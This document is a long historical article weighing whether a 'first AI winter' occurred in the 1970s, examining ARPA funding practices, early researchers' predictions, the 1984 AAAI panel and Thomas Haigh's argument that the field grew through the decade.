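# Was there a first AI winter? The dispute over AI funding and research in the 1970s

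## Who paid for early American AI, and what an AI winter is

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for, and interest in, research on artificial intelligence (AI). The phrase dates from 1984, and later writers applied it to the 1970s. In the standard story, AI researchers promised far more than they could deliver, their sponsors lost patience, and funding collapsed in the mid-1970s. The first AI winter is the slump that supposedly followed, from about 1974 to 1980. Some historians think this slump never happened, or was much milder and narrower than the standard story claims. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, stated this view most bluntly in the title of his 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*.

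Most of the argument concerns the United States, where a single military agency paid for most AI research in the 1960s and asked for very little in return.

### A small field with expensive tools

The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, defines AI more modestly, as the part of computer science that designs systems with the characteristics people associate with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems.

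Between 1956 and 1973, AI research in practice meant writing programs for things that people could do and computers could not. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Their next program, the General Problem Solver of 1957, worked on a wider range of puzzles using heuristics, rules of thumb that save time but sometimes fail. Other researchers worked on chess, English sentences, machine vision and robots. The best-known researchers favoured the symbolic approach, in which a computer manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, over training networks of simulated neurons. It is hard to say how many AI researchers there were, because the field never had clear boundaries and many engineers who worked on pattern recognition did not think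 of themselves as part of it.

Four groups dominated early American AI. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy started the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957. Newell and Simon worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, which became Carnegie Mellon University in 1967. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and founded a laboratory there. The fourth group formed in 1966 at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and built a mobile robot called Shakey. Much of the dispute is about whether the whole field shared the troubles of these leading laboratories.

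Early American AI researchers began with modest support. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop. The director of a military-funded electronics laboratory at MIT verbally agreed to give Minsky and McCarthy a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. Newell and Simon had support from the Air Force, the Office of Naval Research and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up by the Air Force. For a while Newell kept a teletype in his Pittsburgh apartment so that he could debug programs with Shaw, who was at RAND in California. RAND paid the telephone bill, which Newell remembered as $800 a month.

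AI research needed expensive computers. When Carnegie received a large gift from the Mellon family's foundations in 1965, it set aside a million dollars to buy one machine, more than 130 times the Dartmouth grant. Haigh gives this dependence on large computers as one reason why AI was so vulnerable to changes in its sponsors' attitudes. He adds that the early work was concentrated in a few well-connected laboratories and for decades produced little that anyone could sell. Industry was another possible source of money, but IBM, which had helped launch the field, became less interested, and in about 1960 an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI. That left the government, where the military had the money for computing during the Cold War.

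### How ARPA paid

In 1962 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, opened an Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) to pay for computing research. IPTO's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who had taught at MIT. He argued that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would need it. He defined AI broadly, including problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and even graphics. According to the National Research Council, IPTO turned AI from a collection of small projects into a large, high-profile field.

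*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of a later ARPA programme, describes IPTO as an office of one director, a few programme managers, an administrator and one or two secretaries. They often decided on a proposal within weeks, sometimes within days, and sent most of the money to a few "centers of excellence", chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The grants came with few conditions and, according to the book, "virtually no accountability". IPTO's staff would have objected to that phrase, because they thought of themselves as hard judges who knew everyone in the field and quickly moved money away from failing projects. Both descriptions can be true, because the staff judged informally and mostly assessed people.

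Project MAC at MIT is the standard example. The initials stood for both "Machine-Aided Cognition", meaning AI, and "Multiple Access Computer", meaning time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Licklider worked on the proposal with Robert Fano, a former colleague at MIT. He then apparently reviewed it alone and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. Some years later he returned to MIT and ran the project. About a third of Project MAC's $2.3 million a year, or some $770,000, went to AI research, "with few specific objectives", in the National Research Council's words.

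That third also shows why ARPA's early AI budget is hard to establish. Much of the money for AI came within larger grants for computing, so anyone who wants to know whether ARPA's spending on AI later rose or fell must first decide how much of each earlier grant to count as AI.

The arrangements at Carnegie were looser still. The historian Arthur Norberg interviewed Newell in 1991 and published the conversation as *An Interview with Allen Newell*. Newell recalled that Licklider arrived at ARPA with $300,000 of year-end money that he had to spend in six weeks, and wrote to a psychologist he knew at Carnegie, asking for a letter in return. There was no proposal for this money, though proposals did follow a year or so later. When Norberg asked what the group had decided to do with it, Newell answered "just spend it" and said it had supported people. In about 1964 Carnegie moved to what Newell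 called the greatest funding arrangement he had ever heard of. The group always had funding for the next three years, because ARPA added another year of money annually. The researchers only had to describe the work they would do three years later, about which nobody could say much. ARPA also agreed to pay 55 percent of the budget of the university's computation centre, no questions asked, so nobody had to work out which supplies belonged to whom. Newell recalled no technical direction from ARPA in the 1960s.

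In the same interview, he made his most quoted remark about ARPA's officials, "They didn't have any control over the money they'd given us." Once the money arrived, Carnegie was free to decide how to use it.

Newell's remark is good evidence of how researchers at Carnegie saw their grants, but rather weaker evidence that ARPA saw them the same way. He was looking back over two decades or more at a system that had treated him very well, and he was often unsure of dates and sums. He was also explaining a quarrel. In the early 1970s Carnegie set out to build a new computer from a cluster of small ones, using ARPA money it already had, and did not tell ARPA. Larry Roberts, by then IPTO's director, was furious when he found out. Roland and Shiman quote the same words, so their book does not confirm them independently. But the Project MAC budget supports the remark, as does Haigh's summary of the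 period, in which ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competition or any commitment to specific results.

This was close to ideal for the researchers, but it left them with one main patron, whose support depended on personal trust, and few documented results to show anyone who did not share that trust. ARPA tightened its terms after 1969.

### What the researchers promised

The standard story begins with promises, and Herbert Simon made some of the boldest. In 1960 he wrote that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to replace people with machines in "any and all human functions in organizations". In a more famous wording from the same year, machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The first prediction was due by 1985 at the latest and the second by 1980, and neither came true in that time.

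Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks the quotation alone overstates how clearly Simon predicted machines as capable as people. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that they would still be relatively better at them. A manager who types faster than her secretary, for example, may still do well to leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more elsewhere. Simon expected people to remain relatively strong in work that required flexible problem solving, the use of hands and senses, or dealing with others face to face. The economist Richard Langlois, in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), argues that this part of Simon's thinking has held up remarkably well.

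The qualification concerns which jobs people would still hold once machines could do all of them. It does not change the mistaken forecast that machines would be able to do every job within twenty years.

It is less clear that ARPA funded AI because it believed claims like this one. Licklider had published his own expectations in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* in 1960, two years before he had any grants to give. He was willing to concede the distant future to thinking machines, but he expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. He also cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That estimate was too hopeful, but it was much more modest than Simon's. At least one important patron, then, funded AI research without counting on the boldest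 forecast of the day, which weakens the link that the standard story draws between broken promises and lost grants.

### Four things that can fall

An AI winter is usually defined as a period of reduced funding and interest, but "interest" is vague. It helps to separate four things that can fall independently.

Four things can decline in an AI winter. The first is the money that governments, foundations and companies spend on AI research. The second is the number of people, including students, who do the research. The third is the field's reputation among other scientists, officials and the press. Reputation is the hardest to judge because honours arrive late. For example, Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 1975, when doubts about their approach were growing. The fourth is researchers' freedom to choose their own problems, which was extraordinary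 at the leading laboratories in the 1960s.

These often move together, which is presumably why one word came to cover them all, but they don't have to. Suppose a country has two AI laboratories, each with fifty researchers and $2 million a year from the same agency. The agency halves both grants, and each laboratory shrinks to thirty researchers. Over the same few years, forty universities start teaching AI. Each hires two lecturers, pays their salaries from its teaching budget, and gives the pair $20,000 a year for research. Total research funding falls 30 percent, from $4 million to $2.8 million a year, while the number of researchers rises from 100 to 140. The new lecturers will remember rapid growth in a period that the researchers who lost their jobs remember as a disaster.

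In another version of the example, the agency leaves both grants alone but demands a working military demonstration every six months. A researcher who had spent ten years on whatever seemed interesting might still call this a winter, even though neither money nor numbers had changed.

The dispute over the first AI winter depends on which of the four is meant. A cut in ARPA's grants to MIT and Stanford is evidence about funding at two places, but it does not show that fewer people worked on AI. A growing membership list does not show that the leading laboratories kept their grants, or that their researchers could still work on what they liked. Haigh concedes that researchers at the most visible laboratories may have suffered in the 1970s while the number of people interested in AI kept rising.

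## The standard story of a collapse and how it took shape

In the standard story of the first AI winter, researchers won money with large promises, but their programs worked on small problems and failed on bigger ones. Critical reports followed, and the officials who funded the research lost patience and cut the grants. Laboratories could no longer afford some projects, so they abandoned them, and AI stayed short of money and credibility until about 1980.

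### From promises to cuts

Garvey (2018) puts researchers' promises at the centre of *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a short history of American AI up to 1996. He starts with predictions that Simon and Newell published in 1958, two years before Simon's forecasts about human work. They wrote that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music. They added that machines that think, learn and create already existed. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied that such statements were magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that they had a duty to alert the country's intellectual leaders to developments they judged only a decade away. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about thirty years later than they had predicted.

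Garvey thinks these promises persuaded the newly founded ARPA to pay for AI. This is the weakest step in his account, because Licklider's own expectations were modest. Newell wrote in 1984 that support on ARPA's scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings", in a passage the National Research Council quotes. But the standard story doesn't need this step, because even if the promises did not bring in the money, officials could still hold them against the researchers when the results fell short.

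They did fall short, partly because the number of possibilities that programs had to search grew too quickly. Many AI programs tried possible sequences of steps until they found one that reached the goal. With ten choices at each step, there are 100 sequences of two steps and ten billion sequences of ten. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. As computer scientists learned to classify problems by difficulty, they found that AI's central problems were mostly "NP-complete (or worse)". The phrase comes from the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, whom Haigh quotes in his Communications of the ACM column. Roughly, it meant that nobody knew a method that would solve every case without the work exploding as the problem grew.

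One way around these difficulties was to limit a program to a small, simulated world. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis, discussed a simulated table of coloured blocks in typed English. It could work out what a pronoun referred to and answer questions about its own actions. Researchers hoped that the same techniques would extend to ordinary language, but they didn't. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column for the same magazine, that Winograd came to criticise the program, saying that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that SHRDLU was never reliable, even with blocks. SHRDLU is a good example of a disappointing result, but in 1973 it was still one of the field's best advertisements.

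The critical reports come next in the standard story. The ALPAC report had already turned American sponsors against machine translation in 1966, and the Lighthill report attacked much of British AI in 1973. The Defense Department then set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess ARPA's work on AI. According to the National Research Council, the panel included some of the field's major figures and raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. The standard story depends on something like this panel because a report for a British research council had no authority over American grants.

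Most versions also mention the Mansfield Amendment, which fits the standard story less neatly. Congress passed it during the Vietnam War because of public concern about the military's hold on university science, not because of broken promises about AI. A careful defender of the standard story can still argue that when the law forced ARPA's managers to justify research by its military use, they had little to point to in AI after a decade of generous support.

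Finally, ARPA did not renew its Speech Understanding Research programme in 1976. Haigh himself records that its funding for SRI's robot also ended. Peter Hart, who had helped to develop a well-known search method at SRI, lost his project but went on working in AI. He then made his name with PROSPECTOR, a geological expert system, which is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists.

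The cuts of the 1970s may also have done damage that appeared only later. James Hendler, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that the expert systems sold in the 1980s had drawn on earlier basic research. By the end of that decade, he said, they needed new ideas, but because of the cuts none were being developed. If he is right, even a modest cut could have hurt the field long after the money came back. The argument is hard to test because nobody can know what the missing research would have found.

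### What the participants remembered

The best testimony for the standard story comes from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who was a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s. He gave it to Daniel Crevier, a Canadian AI researcher, for Crevier's 1993 history *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence*. In the passages Garvey quotes, Moravec recalled that many of his colleagues were "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". They had promised ARPA too much in their first proposals and delivered far less. They felt they could not promise less the next time, so they promised more.

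A laboratory could fall further short of its promises even while its research was going well. If it promised ten results and delivered four, then promised fifteen and delivered six, its output would rise by half, but its shortfall would grow from six to nine, and its sponsor would have more reason to complain.

Moravec also told Crevier of talk at ARPA that "some of these people were going to be taught a lesson" by having their contracts, worth two million dollars a year, cut to almost nothing.

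Recollections like this deserve weight because budgets seldom show that an official was angry, and an official who cuts a grant out of irritation will probably write down a more respectable reason. People close to the laboratories could have heard the real one. Moravec was also blaming his own side, when it would have been easier to blame ignorant officials.

Others confirm parts of what he said. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's who became a professor at Stanford, remembered the change as the "end of Eden and the beginning of the real world". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records an admission of overpromising by Roger Schank of Yale, who worked on programs that understand language. Schank said that ten years earlier, in about 1974, his colleague Eugene Charniak had kept telling him that he was promising too much, and he had replied that he thought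 he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told his audience. "I haven't done them." Schank did not say that overpromising had cost him a grant.

Moravec's account of ARPA is less reliable than his account of the researchers. He was repeating, many years later, what unnamed officials had supposedly said. He named no contract, at least in the passages that later writers repeat, and a threat to cut contracts to almost nothing is not evidence that anyone carried it out.

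His figure of two million dollars a year also shows that this was the experience of very few AI groups. Even Project MAC as a whole had cost only slightly more. Moravec and Feigenbaum were both at Stanford, and a lecturer at a university that had never had an ARPA contract had no such funding to lose. Haigh points out that people from these well-funded laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their memories became the accepted account in the field. Garvey, who accepts the standard story, similarly warns that AI insiders wrote most of the histories of AI, usually from a narrowly American point of view.

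### The 1984 panel

Schank made his confession in 1984 at "The Dark Ages of AI", a panel discussion at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The first recorded use of the phrase "AI winter" also comes from this panel. At the time, companies were rushing to set up AI groups and government money was plentiful.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened the discussion with a worst case. Strategic Computing, the large programme ARPA had announced in 1983, would collapse within five years. Japan's rival Fifth Generation project and every start-up would fail, and the big companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the severe cooling that some scientists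 expected if soot from a nuclear war blocked out the sun. He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely.

Later accounts disagree about who gave the warning. In October 2014 Wikipedia's article *AI winter* named Schank and Marvin Minsky. *AI Winter* (2021), an entry in an encyclopedia of AI, credits the same pair with coining the term. Other accounts pair Schank with John McDermott. According to the transcript, the speakers were Drew McDermott, Schank, the *Science* journalist Mitchell Waldrop, Ron Ohlander of ARPA, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon. Minsky did not speak, but his name came up because Waldrop had met him at an AI seminar earlier that week.

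The two McDermotts are easy to confuse, but confusing them reverses John McDermott's argument, because he doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts at all. People might overestimate what AI systems could do, how easily beginners could build them, how many projects would succeed or how rarely a finished system would make mistakes. He argued that they would end up better informed, and he saw no reason for them to stop paying for research.

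Schank expected a different kind of trouble from the one later accounts describe. The 2014 Wikipedia article defines an AI winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders then make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Its source is Crevier's book, and the encyclopedia entry also credits the idea to Crevier. Nobody on the panel described this sequence. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried about big companies, which were staffing their AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. He expected those groups to fail and the companies' presidents to complain to the top of the Defense Department.

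No one on the panel called the 1970s a winter. Throughout the transcript, "AI winter" refers to something that might happen. Chandrasekaran asked whether there would be one and predicted an "AI dusk" instead. He considered machine translation as a precedent and rejected it, and a mathematician in the audience recalled the glut of new mathematics PhDs in the late 1960s. Nobody cited the slump that later writers would call the first AI winter, though it had supposedly ended only four years before.

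The 1970s came up once, when an audience member reminded Ohlander that ARPA had paid for speech research early in that decade and that severe cuts had followed, and asked whether the same would happen again. Ohlander had not been at ARPA then, but from talking to people who knew about it, he thought the agency had sacrificed the speech programme for newer projects. He added that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact".

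Earlier Ohlander, an ARPA official, had listed some possible futures for AI to a room full of AI researchers. In one of them, disillusionment would take the field back to where it had stood four or five years before. Since he was speaking in 1984, that meant 1979 or 1980, the tail end of the supposed first winter. He listed this as a different outcome from the collapse in McDermott's worst case.

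This is better evidence of how people talked in 1984 than of what ARPA had spent. Ohlander knew about the speech programme second-hand, and his agency had an interest in reassuring the audience. A remark by Drew McDermott points the other way. He said that the unease was strongest among researchers who had been around for more than about four years, that is, since before 1980. He did not say what they remembered, but bad times would explain their unease.

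### How the 1970s became a winter

For some years after the panel, "the AI winter" usually meant a single slump that began in the late 1980s. In 1988 Raj Reddy, the president of AAAI, suggested that "the mythical AI winter" might already have turned into spring. Hendler and Devika Subramanian announced in 1999 that the AI winter of the past decade was over. The 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook, placed the AI winter soon after 1988.

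People had begun to apply the label to the 1970s by November 1994, when Jim Howe published a retrospective on AI at Edinburgh University. Howe wrote that the Lighthill report had caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics, which lasted for a decade, "the so-called 'AI Winter'". He thought the United States had suffered less, so the winter he described was mainly British. It ran from 1973 to about 1983.

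Crevier's book, published the year before, gave later writers much of their material for an American winter in the 1970s, above all Moravec's testimony. The October 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* relied on Crevier for its accounts of ARPA's impatience and the speech programme. It dated one major winter to 1974–80 and another to 1987–93, and said that Schank and Minsky had "survived" the first.

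In a footnote to the dates, the editors acknowledge that sources disagree and cite two examples, Howe's article and Russell and Norvig's textbook. Neither supports 1974–80. Howe's decade starts in 1973, ends about three years too late and mostly concerns the wrong country, while the sentence from the textbook concerns only the later winter. The dates could still be right, since the editors may have worked them out from events. Their article puts ARPA's cuts in 1973–74, and the commercial boom in AI started in about 1980. In that case, the dates are the editors' own inference, which readers have taken for an established finding.

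The January 2021 version of *AI winter* still gave the dates as 1974–1980. By then, Garvey had written of "the first Winter" as settled history. An undated web page, *This week in The History of AI*, even describes Minsky and Schank as warning of a *second* AI winter in 1984, as if their audience already recognized a first.

Haigh, who argues that the American field grew through the 1970s, complained in 2023 that the first winter was "driven more by online summaries than scholarly history". This is fair about the dates, but Wikipedia's editors were giving a firm outline to a story that people in the field already told. Crevier's book was in print years before Wikipedia existed. Haigh also notes that Wooldridge and other insiders built their histories of AI around changes in government funding, and he cites Wooldridge's book for the claim that Lighthill's attack made funders elsewhere ask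 harder questions.

The outline also fits a popular way of dividing AI's history into periods. Garvey takes his periods from the Japanese researcher Yutaka Matsuo, who counts three AI booms, and Garvey adds that a bust has always followed a boom. A slump in the 1970s conveniently separates the boom that began in the 1950s from the one in the 1980s, but this scheme cannot be evidence for the slump because it assumes there was one.

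### How one claim hardened

Wikipedia's editors also wrote in the 2014 version that "By 1974, funding for AI projects was hard to find." They cited a section of the National Research Council's 1999 history titled "Shift to Applied Research Increases Investment". That increase came mostly in the 1980s, and the editors noted that only the parts about the years before 1980 were relevant.

Those parts do not support the sentence. The Council wrote that ARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". The demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. The Council did not write anywhere in the chapter that money for AI was hard to find by 1974.

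In the same paragraph, the Wikipedia article misapplies a quotation. It says the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required ARPA to fund "mission-oriented direct research, rather than basic undirected research". The Council had taken these words from a 1982 study by James Fleck and used them to describe where ARPA moved money after the Lighthill report and the American Study Group. According to the Council, the amendment itself required "direct and apparent" usefulness to a military function. The article therefore presents a change of emphasis in the 1970s as a legal requirement from 1969, which makes the end of free research look more sudden than it was.

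Accounts of the speech programme also differ. In the Wikipedia version, which follows Crevier, ARPA felt cheated and cancelled Carnegie Mellon's grant in 1974. In the Council's version, the programme ran for its planned five years and ARPA then declined to fund a follow-on programme.

The Council's chapter does contain evidence of real losses. Researchers at the leading laboratories came to feel that ARPA was restricting their freedom, and the Council agreed that "to a certain extent" it was. ARPA also moved money out of robotics, and SRI lost funding as a result.

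The Council's reassuring sentence covers only three universities. The Council relied mainly on published accounts and interviews with the heads of AI centres, and made little use of the funding agencies' records. Researchers at SRI who wanted to keep building robots may well have found money as scarce in 1974 as Wikipedia's editors wrote.

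## The case that there was no first winter

Thomas Haigh accepts that researchers at places like SRI may have had a hard decade, but he denies that they were typical. He set out his case in December 2023 in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Historians of AI have mostly written about a handful of elite laboratories.
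2. Those laboratories depended on ARPA more than the rest of the field did, so they felt any change at ARPA most.
3. Their researchers and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so the field came to remember the 1970s as they did.
4. The field as a whole grew through the 1970s.
5. So there was no broad AI winter in those years.

The case against a first winter rests on the claim that the field as a whole grew. The points about elite laboratories and their memoirs explain how people could have come to believe in a winter that never happened, but they don't show that it never happened. If the rest of the field had shrunk too, the memoirs would have been correct even though they covered only the elite laboratories.

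### A field larger than its famous laboratories

Haigh admits that he too had written about the same few places. To show what such histories leave out, he quotes the bulletin of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI. A few years after the supposed winter, the bulletin divided American AI research into three parts: a few highly visible sites, a large number of sites with fewer workers, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. AI was also becoming established at a much broader range of universities, in several countries.

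People connected to the leading laboratories were certainly the most prominent in the field. Haigh takes an example from Pamela McCorduck's early history of AI. Nearly a thousand people registered for the field's main international conference in 1977, but Minsky, McCarthy, Simon, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those students gave six of the nine invited papers. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh lists seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford.

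Haigh offers two measures to support his claim that the whole field grew. SIGART's membership nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in Google's large collection of English texts. He would have preferred to count students on AI courses, AI researchers, conference attendance and published research. His argument is more cautious than its title, since he calls his two measures "a first step" and only "suspects" that the better ones would show a field slowly becoming a profession rather than a series of booms and busts.

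Haigh also concedes much of what defenders of the standard story usually bring up. He writes that AI's methods "conspicuously failed" to deliver what Simon had promised, whereas computer graphics and databases eventually outdid the optimistic forecasts of the same era. He acknowledges that critics published a series of books attacking AI's claims, that theoretical computer science became the most prestigious part of the discipline, and that American money for machine translation dried up after 1966. Showing that Simon was wrong, or that a leading laboratory lost a grant, therefore doesn't refute Haigh's argument.

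Haigh also did not show that AI researchers made discoveries faster in the 1970s. Membership figures count people who joined a group, and phrase counts include hostile mentions. A field can triple its membership while its central problems stay unsolved, and Haigh thinks something like this happened. He writes that progress on them would come "slowly and painfully". In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), the last column in his series, he calls disappointment the main theme of AI's history before the 2010s, apart from the brief success of expert systems in the 1980s.

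### The winter that Haigh accepts

Haigh does believe in one AI winter, which began in the late 1980s and, in his most recent dating, ran through the 1990s and early 2000s. Companies had bought software for building expert systems, but then found they had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. ARPA had given up on its self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987. Discussion of AI fell sharply in Google's texts during the 1990s. In *Between the Booms* (2024), another column for the magazine, Haigh adds that attendance at AI conferences dropped from a peak in 1986 until about 1999. Research grants also became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers.

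This contrast is the best part of his argument. The phrase count fell when AI was in real trouble, so the lack of a fall in the 1970s means something. If the count rose in every decade, its rise in the 1970s would not be evidence against a winter.

The contrast is limited because the phrase count is the only measure Haigh follows through both periods. SIGART kept growing well into the 1980s, until a new national association replaced it as the field's main organization, so a later fall in its membership would have been hard to interpret. His column gives only one conference figure for the 1970s, for 1977.

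The phrase count also measures how often people used the name, not how much of the work they did. During the 1990s programmers went on writing expert-system rules but called them "business logic", and many neural network researchers called their field machine learning. Some of the fall in talk of AI therefore came from a change of label, much as Drew McDermott had imagined in 1984. People already used the label inconsistently in the 1970s, when ARPA classed its speech programme as AI but IBM did not think of its own speech research that way.

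More awkwardly, use of the phrase stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was at its most generous. Haigh mentions this to show that the conventional golden age fits the curve badly. But it also means that talk about AI can stall while its researchers have plenty of money, and presumably it can grow while they are short of it.

In the slides for a 2023 talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh cites the spread of AI teaching in the 1970s as further evidence against a winter. This should count for little, because AI teaching seems to have held up even in the 1990s, during a winter that everyone accepts. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped AI courses in that decade, or that established AI lecturers left for other subjects in large numbers. In 1991 the ACM's model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten areas that every computer science student should cover.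 Haigh, who was a student at Manchester in those years, remembers a solid training in AI from a group with four specialist lecturers.

The Turing Award is no better as evidence. Haigh treats the lack of AI winners between 1995 and 2010 as a sign of the later winter, but there were also none between 1975 and 1994, a period that includes both the growth he sees in the 1970s and the boom of the 1980s.

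### Later statements and replies

In February 2024 Haigh wrote, this time without qualification, that the first AI winter "never happened". In January 2025 he told a mailing list for historians of computing that his series of five columns was complete. He also announced a longer version, a book of about 50,000 words for MIT Press with the working title *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*.

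On his web page *AI History Project*, he explains that he treats AI as a brand because its technologies, uses, sponsors and research questions have changed so much since the 1950s that there is little technical continuity to follow. He instead follows the name and the claims people have attached to it. This approach suits his evidence, since a historian of a brand will naturally count how often people use the name and how many join groups that carry it, and will have less reason to add up grants.

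In January 2026 Haigh discussed AI winters in the technology podcast episode *Welcome to the Pitt* (2026). According to *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, the podcast network TWiT's summary of the interview, he described a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon while membership and conference attendance grew and AI spread internationally. He reportedly said that insiders, especially at MIT, applied the winter label to the 1970s only in the 1990s. TWiT marks the summary as AI-generated and human-reviewed, so its wording is not reliable evidence of what he said. It also concludes that the AI winter is "mostly a myth" without distinguishing the 1970s from the late 1980s, which contradicts Haigh's own columns. Its claims about attendance and international growth go further than the evidence in his 2023 column.

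Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of Haigh's argument. When Haigh announced the end of the series, James Cortada (2025), a historian of computing at the University of Minnesota, replied with congratulations. He said that he had read only one of the columns, and that historical research on AI had begun only in the past two decades. Because the field is so young, the lack of a rebuttal is weak evidence that Haigh is right.

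### More people, but how much money?

Haigh's argument is weakest where it draws conclusions about funding from the number of people involved in AI. In the 2023 column, he describes the later winter as a time when "faith and funding for AI dwindled dramatically". By that standard, anyone who denies a winter in the 1970s should show that funding did not dwindle then, but the column has no budget figures for those years. People could join SIGART without a research grant, and some people interested in AI worked in other fields.

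Growth can even make money scarcer for each researcher. SIGART's membership nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, so if American funding for AI had stayed level, the money per member would have fallen by almost two-thirds. This is only an illustration, because many members were not looking for grants and nobody knows how many were. But researchers could have truthfully complained that money was hard to find even if the total had not fallen.

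Timing is also a problem, because some of the field's growth in the 1970s may have come from generous funding in the 1960s. The National Research Council credits ARPA's favoured centres with training many of the people who took AI to other universities. A student who started a doctorate on ARPA money in 1969 might have become a lecturer elsewhere in 1975. That new post would count as growth even if the laboratory that trained the student was losing grants that year. MIT and Stanford graduates dominated among textbook authors, which makes this delayed effect more plausible because it suggests that the wider field drew heavily on a few places.

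Haigh could reasonably answer that people do not keep joining a field for five years if it has no money and no job prospects. After 1986, conference attendance fell within a few years of the trouble starting. The rapid growth of the 1970s therefore makes a general collapse unlikely, but there could still have been a serious cut in research grants, especially at the places that had been getting most of them.

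### Harder terms without a general collapse

A third view, between Haigh's and the standard story, is that ARPA moved its money and set stricter terms, but AI research as a whole did not collapse. Its main sources are the National Research Council's history and the book by Roland and Shiman.

Roland and Shiman's account centers on George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who directed ARPA from 1975 to 1977. Earlier, as a senior research official at the Defense Department, he had received the findings of the American Study Group, which assessed ARPA's AI work after the Lighthill report. As director, he asked six questions of every proposal, including what would count as success and what the "mid-term" exams would be. He called ARPA "NSF West" because he thought it behaved like the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose purpose was to fund basic research.

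As he remembered it, a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people and not ask questions. He refused. He scoffed at others who said they were too busy to write proposals. When they said AI was too complicated to explain to outsiders, he studied the material himself. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He went through each of the agency's contracting documents looking for concrete results and deadlines, and often decided that an AI programme was too unfocused to fund.

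Heilmeier wanted to keep funding AI. He cut basic research and made drastic cuts to speech work, but he supported a simulated Navy command centre for war games and computers built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language. IPTO's total budget stayed flat while he was director. The share for basic research fell from about 60 percent at the start of the decade to 42 percent by the 1980 budget. A researcher who could help build the command centre might have gained funding while a colleague who worked on theorem proving lost a grant.

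Roland and Shiman put less blame on broken promises than the standard story does, and more on the politics of the time, when the Vietnam War and Watergate had made Congress suspicious of the military. They write that Congress repealed the Mansfield Amendment after a year, but the Defense Department kept the stricter policies it had adopted to comply. Haigh dates legislation of this kind to 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, whereas the Council dates the amendment to 1969. By the Council's date, the pressure to justify research by its military use began well before Lighthill wrote his report.

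Some of the move to applied research may have been only a change in how the work was described. Larry Roberts, who directed IPTO before Heilmeier's time, recalled that his office wrote its submissions to Congress on AI to stress the possible impact rather than the theory. Roland and Shiman also never got full access to the agency's records. The essayist Gwern recounts in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, that Roland and Shiman asked officials to name one document from the 1980s Strategic Computing programme that they could take at face value, and the officials could not. That programme came later, but the officials' failure to name one is a good reason not to treat a budget label as proof of what researchers were doing.

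The Council's evidence has a different weakness. Its reassuring sentence about ARPA's AI money for three universities may not cover 1974 to 1980 at all, because it comes in a passage about changes under Roberts, who took over IPTO in 1969 and left before Heilmeier became ARPA's director. The increase in funding the Council describes came mostly in the 1980s. The Council is therefore a better source for the harder terms than for steady funding during the supposed winter.

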